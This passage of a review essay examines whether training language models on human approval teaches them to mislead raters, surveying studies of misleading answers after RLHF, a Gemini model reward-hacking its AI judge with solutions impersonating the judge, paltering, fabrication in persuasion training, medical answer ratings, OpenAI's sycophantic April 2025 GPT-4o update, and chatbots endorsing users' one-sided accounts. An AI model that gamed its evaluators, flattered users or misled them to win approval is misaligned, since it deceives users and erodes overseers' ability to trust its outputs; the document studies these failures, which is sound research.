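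The critics also tested only one of the three set-ups. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they had a tight academic budget. They expected the task-specific reward to have the same problem, because that reward model never saw the passage either.

### The reply and what survives

The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that the flawed rewards were a deliberate part of a *model organism*, a system that researchers build with a known weakness so they can study it. They add that they did not intend the models to deceive human raters, and that they did not prompt for deception, train on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception.

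They also defend the set-up as realistic, saying that common training software cuts off long inputs and that companies without the computing power of the leading laboratories may have to do the same. They withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people who don't have time to check a long article, as earlier research on AI oversight had done.

The last point has some merit. People often rate answers without reading the sources, and a reward model trained on their ratings learns little about whether the sources support the answer. But as the critics note, the judges in that earlier research had help, including debates between models and a tool that confirmed quotations. The task-specific ratings also came from people with no time limit. And raters' limited time is no reason to withhold the passage from the model being trained, since a developer who wanted correct answers would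 provide it.

Readers of the original paper could not easily have known this. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the text doesn't point out the omission or mention the shortened passages. Wen and colleagues described their pipeline as standard and contrasted it with experiments that induce deception on purpose. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that other papers cite the result as a natural example of misalignment, which the reply's description of a model organism doesn't support.

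The measurements on people still hold, because the critique concerns how the models were trained, not the ratings. Raters who had the passage in front of them approved wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often after the model was trained, even though the answers were the same. Training on a reward that couldn't detect falsehood produced arguments that led real people, as well as the reward model, to accept wrong answers. The claim that ordinary RLHF does this by default does not hold for the reading task, and the size of the effect there doesn't indicate how large it would be in a well-designed pipeline.

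The programming result is more credible because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward depended on running the program. Even the critics say in the LessWrong version that they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off inputs and outputs explained most of the effect. However, the result comes from ten raters and a hand-written reward, and nobody has rerun that training without the length limits.

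The corrected experiment bears on the early-warning hypothesis because it shows that training for approval can make answers more accurate. Answering correctly was an effective way to earn reward when the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it against the passage. Training should favor persuasion more on questions where either condition is missing. The critics accept that training for approval can teach models to mislead, and note that companies have already seen this happen when training on feedback from users. They question how much it happens when developers train on ratings from hired annotators.

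Fluri has since joined Gupta, Nutter and colleagues in arguing that studies of deception, sycophancy and related behaviour often overinterpret their results because of vague concepts, fragile datasets and weak tests of cause (*Position*, 2026).

### Later experiments

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the human study with a corrected pipeline. The closest later test used an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model judging whether each solution was correct. They used the answer key only to measure the results.

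Accuracy rose to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. Missing information was the explanation in the reading task, but it can't be here, because a mathematics problem contains what is needed to solve it. If training on human ratings follows the same course, Chandna and colleagues' corrected run may have ended before any exploitation began.

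Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, and the model learned to exploit it faster. This fits the idea that poor checkers are easier to fool, but each model trained against its own judge, so the two judges saw different solutions. A comparison of rater levels would show every rater the same solutions. Some of the tricks would also be unlikely to work on people. By 60% of the way through training, almost all the model's solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or another participant. Training a second player to argue against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer and raised peak accuracy to about 75%.

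Other experiments have looked at misleading language without measuring whether raters could detect wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

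Sceptical raters may not solve the problem. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained to change a receiver's belief about whether to convict in cases based on Old Bailey trials. Because the reward depended only on the outcome, false information and misrepresentation became more common, especially when the receiver was harder to persuade. RLHF doesn't reward persuasion so directly, but the result suggests that raters who are reluctant to approve, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, could increase the incentive to fabricate.

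Explanations can also affect approval of wrong answers when the model's accuracy is held constant. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged answers from an AI that was right half the time. One type of explanation led them to accept a high proportion of wrong answers, while explanations that gave both the merits and the demerits of an answer did best. In the study, *false trust* means the share of approved answers that are wrong. At 50% accuracy this equals f/(h + f), where f is the share of wrong answers approved and h is the share of correct answers approved, so the figures can't be compared directly with Wen and colleagues' false approval rates, which measure f alone.

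## Medical answers judged by junior doctors, a specialist and the public

Wen and colleagues used only one level of rater. A study at Hannover Medical School in Germany used three levels, all doctors, to judge the same answers to questions about medicines. The doctors almost always preferred the same answer but often disagreed about which answers contained errors. Other studies suggest that lay people can miss errors too, although how many they miss depends heavily on how obvious the errors are.

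### Three doctors and 70 drug queries

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 consecutive queries that the school's drug information centre received between June and October 2023. Nearly all came from physicians and concerned a particular patient, and more than half involved drugs that might interact. The centre's physicians and pharmacists had drafted a reply to each, and a senior physician had checked it. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 the same queries in the original German, with no further instructions.

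Of the three raters, the beginner had one year of professional experience, in internal medicine and clinical toxicology. The advanced rater had four years in internal medicine, and the expert was a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years. For each query, they saw both answers, unlabelled and in random order. They graded the quality of the information from 1 to 5, chose the better answer, and said whether they had found factual errors in either.

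| | Beginner (1 year) | Advanced (4 years) | Expert (23 years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Reported an error in the chatbot's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Reported an error in the physicians' answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Median quality, chatbot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Median quality, physicians | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three raters chose the physicians' answer on at least 67 of the 70 queries, but their error reports were much less consistent. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.943 for preference and 0.486 for errors. We can calculate from the second figure that the raters disagreed about errors in 43 of the 140 answers.

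Recording only preferences would therefore have missed most of the difference between the raters, as well as errors in the preferred answers. The expert chose the physicians' answer every time but reported an error in 12 of those 70 answers.

### Experience and error reports

Krichevsky and colleagues write that error detection reflected the raters' expertise. The expert did find the most errors, but the beginner reported errors in 32 chatbot answers and the advanced rater in only 23. The beginner probably wasn't just stricter overall, because they reported slightly fewer errors than the advanced rater in the physicians' answers. The beginner may have been more suspicious of the chatbot. Training in toxicology, the study of the harmful effects of drugs and other substances, may also have been more useful here than three extra years in internal medicine. With only one rater at each level,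 the study can't distinguish these explanations from ordinary differences between individuals.

A higher number of reports doesn't prove better checking either, since some of the reported errors may not have been errors. The study had no independent answer key. If the expert's verdicts served as one, 39 chatbot answers would be wrong. The beginner reported errors in 32 answers, so they would have missed at least 7 of the 39. The advanced rater would have missed at least 16. Their false approval rates would be at least 18% and 41%, respectively. But this calculation assumes the expert is always right, so it can't measure the expert's own checking ability.

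The raters also differed on what counted as an error. Their comments show that they sometimes counted missing information, which may have inflated the figures for the physicians, whose answers were shorter (a median of 77 words, against 186 for ChatGPT). Two other investigators picked out the most clinically relevant errors on each side. The physicians' were all omissions, such as failing to mention that two drugs together increased the risk of bleeding. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. These sentences would look correct to a patient who doesn't know the drug names.

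The near-unanimous preference may be partly due to the raters knowing who had written each answer. They correctly identified the chatbot's answer for 98.6% to 100% of queries, even though it was unlabelled. All three raters also co-wrote the study. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend testing newer models than ChatGPT 3.5, the free version when they collected the answers.

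A similar study in Denmark had the opposite result. According to Krichevsky and colleagues, Helgestad and colleagues found that evaluators rated ChatGPT 3.5's answers to clinicians' drug questions as good as or better than physicians' answers in 39 of 49 cases, and the newer ChatGPT 4.0's in 48 of 49. These evaluators were not independent and knew which answers came from ChatGPT. Someone comparing successive releases would look for this kind of rise, but ratings alone can't show whether accuracy also rose.

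### Lay people and answers of low accuracy

The Hannover beginner still knew far more medicine than most patients. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied the general public in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which the journal NEJM AI published as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where patients ask physicians questions, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions.

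Four physicians then judged whether all the information in each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if no physician chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". 56% of the answers were rated high accuracy and 44% low accuracy.

In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten questions, each with one answer. The answers came from a pool of 30 written by doctors and 60 by GPT-3, half of them high-accuracy and half low-accuracy, and the participants didn't know the source. They said whether each answer was valid and rated it in other ways from 1 to 5.

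| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy | Complete and satisfactory | Would follow the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

The 8-point difference in validity between high- and low-accuracy answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). If "valid" means approval and "low accuracy" means incorrect, the true approval rate h is 0.95 and the false approval rate f is 0.87, so h − f is only 0.08. At these rates, the public would approve 91% of all 150 GPT-3 answers, although physicians considered only 56% of them highly accurate. The gap between approval and correctness would be about 0.35.

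Both assumptions are doubtful. A participant might call an answer valid because it was a reasonable reply to the question, without judging every fact in it correct. A low-accuracy answer wasn't always wrong, because three "maybes" were enough for that label, and the physicians' instructions defined "maybe" as information that was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation.

A follow-up experiment casts further doubt on the physicians' labels. The four physicians knew they were judging AI answers. Three of them also rated the doctors' replies, again knowing the source, and scored the AI answers much lower for accuracy than the doctors' replies. Six other physicians rated the same material without knowing who had written it and found no significant difference in accuracy. Because the two rounds used different physicians, knowledge of the source may not explain the whole change. Still,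 the original physicians may have labeled some acceptable AI answers as low accuracy, in which case the public was not wrong to approve of them.

The title's claim that people overtrust AI should also be read with some care, because participants approved most answers from every source. In a separate experiment, people guessing whether an answer came from a doctor or an AI were right only 50% to 53% of the time. Participants in the main experiment may have rated the doctors' answers lower partly because of how they were written. They found GPT-3's answers significantly easier to understand, with average ratings of 4.58 for the high-accuracy answers and 4.48 for the low-accuracy ones, compared with 3.97 for the doctors' answers. Yet the three types of answer did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula.

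One question shows why clear writing is a poor guide to correctness. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Its answer is short, clear and cautious, and a reader would need to know what causes the condition to spot the error.

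### Obvious and less obvious errors

People did much better in an experiment where the errors were more obvious. For *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) had an AI tool write 15 short medical conversations, three for each of five common problems. In each set of three, the chatbot's advice was accurate in two conversations and inaccurate in one. The conversations also varied in tone (confident or tentative) and in whether they included a disclaimer. The 115 participants, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, rated how much they agreed that the advice was accurate.

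| Problem | Approved the accurate advice (two versions) | Approved the inaccurate advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 80.0%, 69.6% | 35.7% |
| Chest pain | 79.1%, 87.0% | 27.0% |
| Rash | 65.2%, 86.1% | 21.7% |
| Child with high fever | 74.8%, 61.7% | 17.4% |
| Heartburn | 73.0%, 75.7% | 11.3% |

On average, participants approved 75% of the accurate advice and 23% of the inaccurate advice, so h − f was about 0.53, compared with 0.08 in Shekar and colleagues' experiment. Participants who withheld approval had not always recognised the errors, because about a fifth of the verdicts on inaccurate advice were neutral, rising to nearly a third for chest pain.

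The false approval rate for the headache advice was three times that for the heartburn advice. The wording of the advice seems to explain this gap better than how well known each condition's dangers are. The inaccurate heartburn answer told the user to ignore the symptom because heartburn is never dangerous. The headache answer said the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water, which is sensible for many headaches but could delay urgent care for one that affects a person's sight. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people more easily spot false reassurance about conditions widely known to be dangerous, such as chest pain, than about ambiguous ones, such as heartburn. Their figures don't fit this, since the heartburn advice had the lowest false approval rate and the chest pain advice the second highest.

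Correcting only the heartburn and fever answers would raise the average false approval rate from 23% to 28% without making any answer more persuasive, as with the translation system that lost its obvious errors. Denecke and Gabarron's tool also wrote its errors on request. Mistakes a chatbot makes when asked for a correct answer may be harder to notice, which is one likely reason why Shekar and colleagues' participants approved so many more.

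Tentative wording barely changed how confident the chatbot seemed. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its confidence 5.0 on average in the tentative conversations and 4.9 in the confident ones. Accuracy made a much larger difference, with averages of 5.4 for accurate advice and 4.0 for inaccurate advice. When people rate how confident a chatbot sounds, they may partly be reporting whether they believe it.

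Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. In conversations with a disclaimer, the share who said they would ranged from 50.4% for accurate advice about a rash to 88.7% for the inaccurate heartburn advice. The content of the advice probably mattered more than the disclaimer, although the disclaimers also differed in wording and strength.

Participants who felt more confident in understanding health information did not trust the advice significantly more or less overall. Health knowledge could still help people check advice, because a knowledgeable person should trust accurate advice more and inaccurate advice less, and the two effects could cancel out. Denecke and Gabarron's statistical model estimated one effect of health literacy across all the conversations, so it couldn't detect this pattern. They also relied on participants' ratings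 of their own understanding, which are a weak basis for sorting people into rater levels.

The experiment has no expert group for comparison. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the advice accurate or inaccurate themselves, and no clinician checked their labels. They showed the conversations in a fixed order and did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer, so they describe their results as exploratory.

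### Patients and clinicians judging newer models

Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* that little is known about how doctors with different levels of experience judge AI answers to patients' questions. Comparisons between doctors and patients are somewhat easier to find, and they don't always show a difference.

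In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, patients and five physicians ranked answers from four systems, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Google Search. Both groups most often put Gemini first and Google Search last. Physicians ranked Gemini first 63% of the time and Google Search last 57% of the time.

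This is evidence that patients and doctors don't always want different things from an answer, but it is weak evidence about whether patients can spot mistakes. The physicians rated medical correctness favourably for every system, so there were probably few serious mistakes. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong, and patients approve 90% of those while physicians approve 10%. If the two groups treat correct answers alike, their total approval will differ by only 4 points (0.8 × 5), even though patients miss nine times as many errors. As models improve, total approval becomes a less sensitive way to compare rater levels.

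The physicians also agreed very little with one another. The reliability of a single physician's ratings was 0.109 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging all five raised it to only 0.379. By the standard formula for averaging raters, reaching 0.8 would take about 33 physicians. Reliability is hard to achieve when nearly every answer is rated well, because the raters have few real differences to agree on. Even so, a study that used one or two physicians as its expert level would measure their personal standards as much as their expertise.

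Experts can reverse their verdict when asked a different question. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, 20 physicians compared radiologists' reports with versions simplified by an AI model. They preferred the radiologist's version in 74% of evaluations but judged the AI version better suited to patients in 81%. They also rated the AI version at least correct in 72% of evaluations and potentially misleading in 10.5%. If patients preferred the simplified reports, their choice would match the physicians' judgment of which version suits patients but contradict the physicians' own preference.

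Experts sometimes rate AI answers higher for accuracy as well. Three physiotherapists did so in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, which compared one AI answer with one human answer. The AI answer had about 290 words and the human one about 55, so the AI answer had much more room for accurate detail. But experts don't always prefer longer answers, since the Hannover doctors preferred answers less than half as long as the chatbot's.

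Much of the other research measures how people perceive the answers. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies published up to early 2025, mostly of older models and none of them randomised trials. Eight of the ten measured empathy. In the four whose results the reviewers could combine, AI answers scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy, a large difference. Results for patient satisfaction were mixed. An answer can be rated highly for empathy even if its medical advice is wrong, so these ratings can reveal misplaced approval only alongside a separate check of the facts.

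## Flattery and emotional support: what trained raters noticed and users did not

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it was too eager to please. Ordinary users had liked the new version in tests, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was wrong with it. Of all known releases, this one comes closest to showing the warning sign that the early-warning hypothesis predicts. Two studies of emotional support had lay people and trained raters judge the same AI responses, but only one found a clear difference between the groups.

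Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It usually takes the form of flattery and agreement, but the definition covers anything that exploits evaluators' quirks to make a response look better without improving it. Wen and colleagues' models won approval for wrong answers to questions that didn't personally concern the raters. Winning approval with flattery is easier because users often want to believe it, and knowing the subject may not protect them. An accountant who asks about her own business plan can check the figures and still enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant.

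### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such updates. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

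The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

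A small change in how reward signals are weighted can reverse what training rewards. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the signal from users scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the users' signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third, so raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough to make training favour flattery over honesty. OpenAI gave no figures for its weights, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that its teams traced the problem to putting too much weight on conversations that users had liked. Their *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

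Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of test questions (*offline evaluations*) and has its own experts try it. It then gives the model to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares versions by users' ratings, preferences and habits. The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested users liked it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the responses of this version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

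The expert testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. Some of them said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, and that these testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but they differ on whether the experts had identified the fault or only sensed it.

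OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot said it had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

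The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. The company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the expert testers did not object to the March version, they missed a milder case of the same fault.

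### How closely the release fits the hypothesis

Unlike the earlier cases, this episode involves both training on approval and judges with different levels of expertise. The developer rewarded approval from ordinary users, other ordinary users preferred the result, and people with more training had doubts before the release. A rule to wait when such groups disagree would have stopped the update.

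However, the testers gave impressions, such as that the model felt slightly off. They did not grade verified answers, so nobody can calculate a false approval rate from their feedback. Many of the responses they disliked probably could not be checked, since questions such as whether a soggy cereal cafe would succeed have no answer key. The offline evaluations, which included mathematics and coding, generally looked good, so the update may not have made the model less accurate on questions with verifiable answers.

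Users could also have preferred the update for other reasons. It changed several things besides the thumbs signal, and engineers had been trying to improve the model at science and coding, which could have raised approval by itself. OpenAI's A/B metrics covered everything people did with ChatGPT, so they can't separate approval of flattery from approval of better answers.

Users rated replies to their own questions while getting on with something else, whereas testers were looking for faults with a written standard in mind. A tester who asked for an opinion on her own poem might have been as easy to please as anyone. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from personal interest, attention or standards rather than from their ability to check replies.

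Many users did notice the flattery once the update reached everyone. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy one compliment but start to doubt them all after ten in a day, and a thumbs-up on a single reply can't capture that change. Another possibility is that the people who complained were experienced users, better at spotting flattery than the average participant in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

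The testers' doubts may have been less informative than they look in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o by then, and it hasn't said how often testers had similar doubts about versions that caused no trouble. If they had felt uneasy about most releases, their unease would have been a poor reason to stop the one in April.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said it would adjust its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers before some launches. The commitment closest to a comparison of rater levels was to block a release over problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, based on qualitative judgements even when A/B tests looked good.

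OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring the model's responses for sycophancy on conversations like those in ChatGPT and using the score as part of the reward in training. On the company's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

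These are large improvements, but they need a check from outside the training process, because a model rewarded for a low sycophancy score can learn to please users in ways the scoring misses instead of learning to behave better. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on LessWrong, raises the worry that training against visible sycophancy will leave a subtler kind that users don't notice. Like the translation system's subtle errors, the remaining flattery would then win more approval from users than the old kind did. Trained raters would be needed more than before, even though measured sycophancy had fallen.

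OpenAI also began collecting expert judgements more systematically. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to compare how an updated GPT-5 and earlier models responded to people in serious distress. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations likely to draw out bad responses.

| Type of conversation | Responses reviewed | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o |
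| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

Pairs of clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. No lay raters judged the same responses, so the results can't show whether ordinary people would have noticed the improvement.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 colder and felt as if they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This looks like the reverse of the April disagreement, with experts approving of a change that some users resented. But the clinicians judged rare and difficult conversations, while the users were reacting to everyday ones, and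 the people who complained may not have been typical. The pressure on the company is clearer, because a developer that follows its experts' advice may lose approval and customers, and would see both losses in its data immediately.

### Comfort and agreement in emotional support

The flattery of April 2025 was obvious enough for users to joke about. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied something quieter, which is how readily a model agrees with a distressed person's account of events. With help from a clinical psychologist, they sorted supportive responses into three kinds of behaviour:

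- *Soothe* means offering comfort, for example by calling the person's feelings understandable, calming them down or affirming their worth.
- *Reframe* means offering another view of what happened, explaining the person's reaction in psychological terms, or gently disputing who is to blame.
- *Endorse* means agreeing with the person's view of what caused the situation or who was at fault, or raising the emotional intensity.

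Suppose a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't care about them. A response can soothe the user by saying that it hurts to be let down, and reframe the cancellation by suggesting that the friend might have been exhausted. The same response can also endorse the user's interpretation by saying that the friend clearly doesn't value them, which the model can't know because it has heard only one side.

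The researchers took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models then scored nearly 9,000 responses. These are the average differences from the responses written without instructions, in standard deviations:

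| Behaviour | Friend | Therapist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both personas were more comforting than the default, but the friend agreed more with the user and the therapist agreed less. The friend agreed more mainly by stating other people's motives or future events as fact and by taking the user's side on questions of blame. Its tone was not more emotional, which may make the agreement harder to notice. The model also agreed more with people who were venting than with people who were asking for advice.

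Chi and colleagues had two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme code 60 of the responses without knowing which persona had produced them. They also recruited 94 adults in the United States, who each read one post and its three responses without knowing that an AI had written the responses. These lay raters used a simplified version of the experts' checklist and rated how helpful and desirable each response was from 0 to 4. They covered 90 responses, including the 60 that the experts had coded, with about three people rating each one.

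Both experts marked endorsement as present in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%). When both experts marked it absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The lay raters gave the friend an average helpfulness score of 2.87 and the therapist 2.78, a difference well within the half-point margin that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as equivalent.

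An instance is one type of endorsement in one response, so a single response can contain up to three instances. Instances from the same response are not independent, so the interval probably understates the true uncertainty.

Chi and colleagues describe endorsement as a blind spot, but their figures for the other two behaviours make it look less special. Subtracting the share of absent behaviours that lay raters wrongly reported from the share of present ones that they caught gives a measure similar to h − f:

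| Behaviour | Caught when present | Reported when absent | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soothe | 86% | 41% | 45 |
| Reframe | 67% | 20% | 47 |
| Endorse | 60% | 14% | 46 |

By this measure, the lay majority could tell whether endorsement was present about as well as it could for soothing or reframing. It missed more endorsement because lay raters were more reluctant to report it. However, individual lay raters agreed with one another much less about endorsement (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about soothing (0.29) or reframing (0.27).

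The experts found endorsement hard to judge too. Their kappa for it was 0.40 (interval 0.04 to 0.64), compared with 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing. The comparison with lay raters used only instances on which both experts agreed, so each expert would have to score 100%. A third expert might also have missed some of the 30 instances, and without one there is no expert score to compare with the 60%. On endorsement, the average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.41, about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This comparison favours the lay raters because averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, but even with averaging they fell short of the experts' agreement on soothing (0.53 against 0.80) and reframing (0.51 against 0.69).

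A more basic problem is that endorsement is sometimes correct. Someone whose employer has cheated them may be right to blame the employer, and agreeing with them is then both kind and accurate. The experts recorded whether endorsement was present, not whether it was justified, so the 40% that lay raters missed is not a false approval rate. Statements about other people's motives come closest to factual errors, because a model that has read only one person's post has little basis for them. The study also did not follow anyone over time to see whether endorsement did harm, a limit that Chi and colleagues acknowledge.

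The equal helpfulness ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the main set of responses, the friend and therapist personas differed by only about 0.31 standard deviations in endorsement, and the therapist was also more soothing and did more reframing. Raters who noticed every endorsement and disliked it might still have given the two personas similar averages. Comparing ratings of responses with and without endorsement would test this more directly. Lay raters gave the friend a slightly higher desirability score (2.93 against 2.67), but the differences among the three personas were not statistically significant.

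In one respect, the study may overestimate what users notice, because its lay raters had a checklist and were reading replies to strangers. A person who has just described their own bad day has no checklist and may be glad to hear that they were right. Using replies to strangers also partly addresses a weakness of the GPT-4o episode, where users' personal interest in the replies could explain why they were less critical than the testers. Chi and colleagues' lay raters had no such interest and still missed much of what the trained raters marked.

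### When users and therapists agreed

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) found no such difference between lay people and professionals. They took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public website where licensed therapists answer mental health questions. For each question, they paired one therapist's answer with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, each rated both answers to three questions without being told that an AI might have written some of the answers.

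Both groups rated the AI answers as clearer, more supportive, more respectful and better at answering the question, and liked them more overall. Only the therapists were asked whether the answers were professionally acceptable, and they rated the AI answers higher on that too.

The evidence is weaker for therapists. All 15 comparisons among the public remained significant under a strict correction for multiple tests, but only 3 of the therapists' 18 did, all for Gemini. With 23 therapists, even a strong preference can fail such a test, so this doesn't mean their preference was weaker.

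Several features of the study made disagreement unlikely. Most questions concerned qualities such as clarity and respect, which any reader can judge. The researchers had also made sure that no answer contained harmful content, so the therapists had few serious mistakes to catch. If nearly all the answers were sound, both groups were right to approve of them, and we can infer little from their agreement about how either would rate a bad one. The human answers came from a public message board and may not have been the therapists' best work. The AI answers were also significantly longer, and both groups could have liked them for that reason.

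The doctors at Hannover also agreed on which answer they preferred, and differed only when Krichevsky and colleagues asked about errors. Chi and colleagues likewise found the clearest differences when they asked about particular behaviours. Wang and colleagues asked the therapists for a professional judgement, but not whether an answer contained a mistake or took the user's side too readily. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Chi and colleagues, although they show that expertise alone doesn't make people rate AI support lower.

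Despite their ratings, only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend chatbots to patients even for general information about mental health, and 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend them for the kind of advice given in therapy sessions. About three quarters of the public also preferred to take their own questions to a human therapist. One therapist worried that chatbots can miss crucial information, including safety concerns. The researchers' screening may have kept this kind of failure out of the survey.

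## Fiction: a difference between trained and general readers that narrowed after fine-tuning

In fiction, trained and general readers at first disagreed sharply about AI writing. After researchers fine-tuned a model on books by the authors it was imitating, both groups preferred its writing to that of human writers. One analysis found that the gap between the groups had closed, while another, with a larger number of general readers, found that it had only narrowed. Both results are hard to interpret because fiction has no correct answers to check the readers' judgments against.

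### The contest between writers and models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

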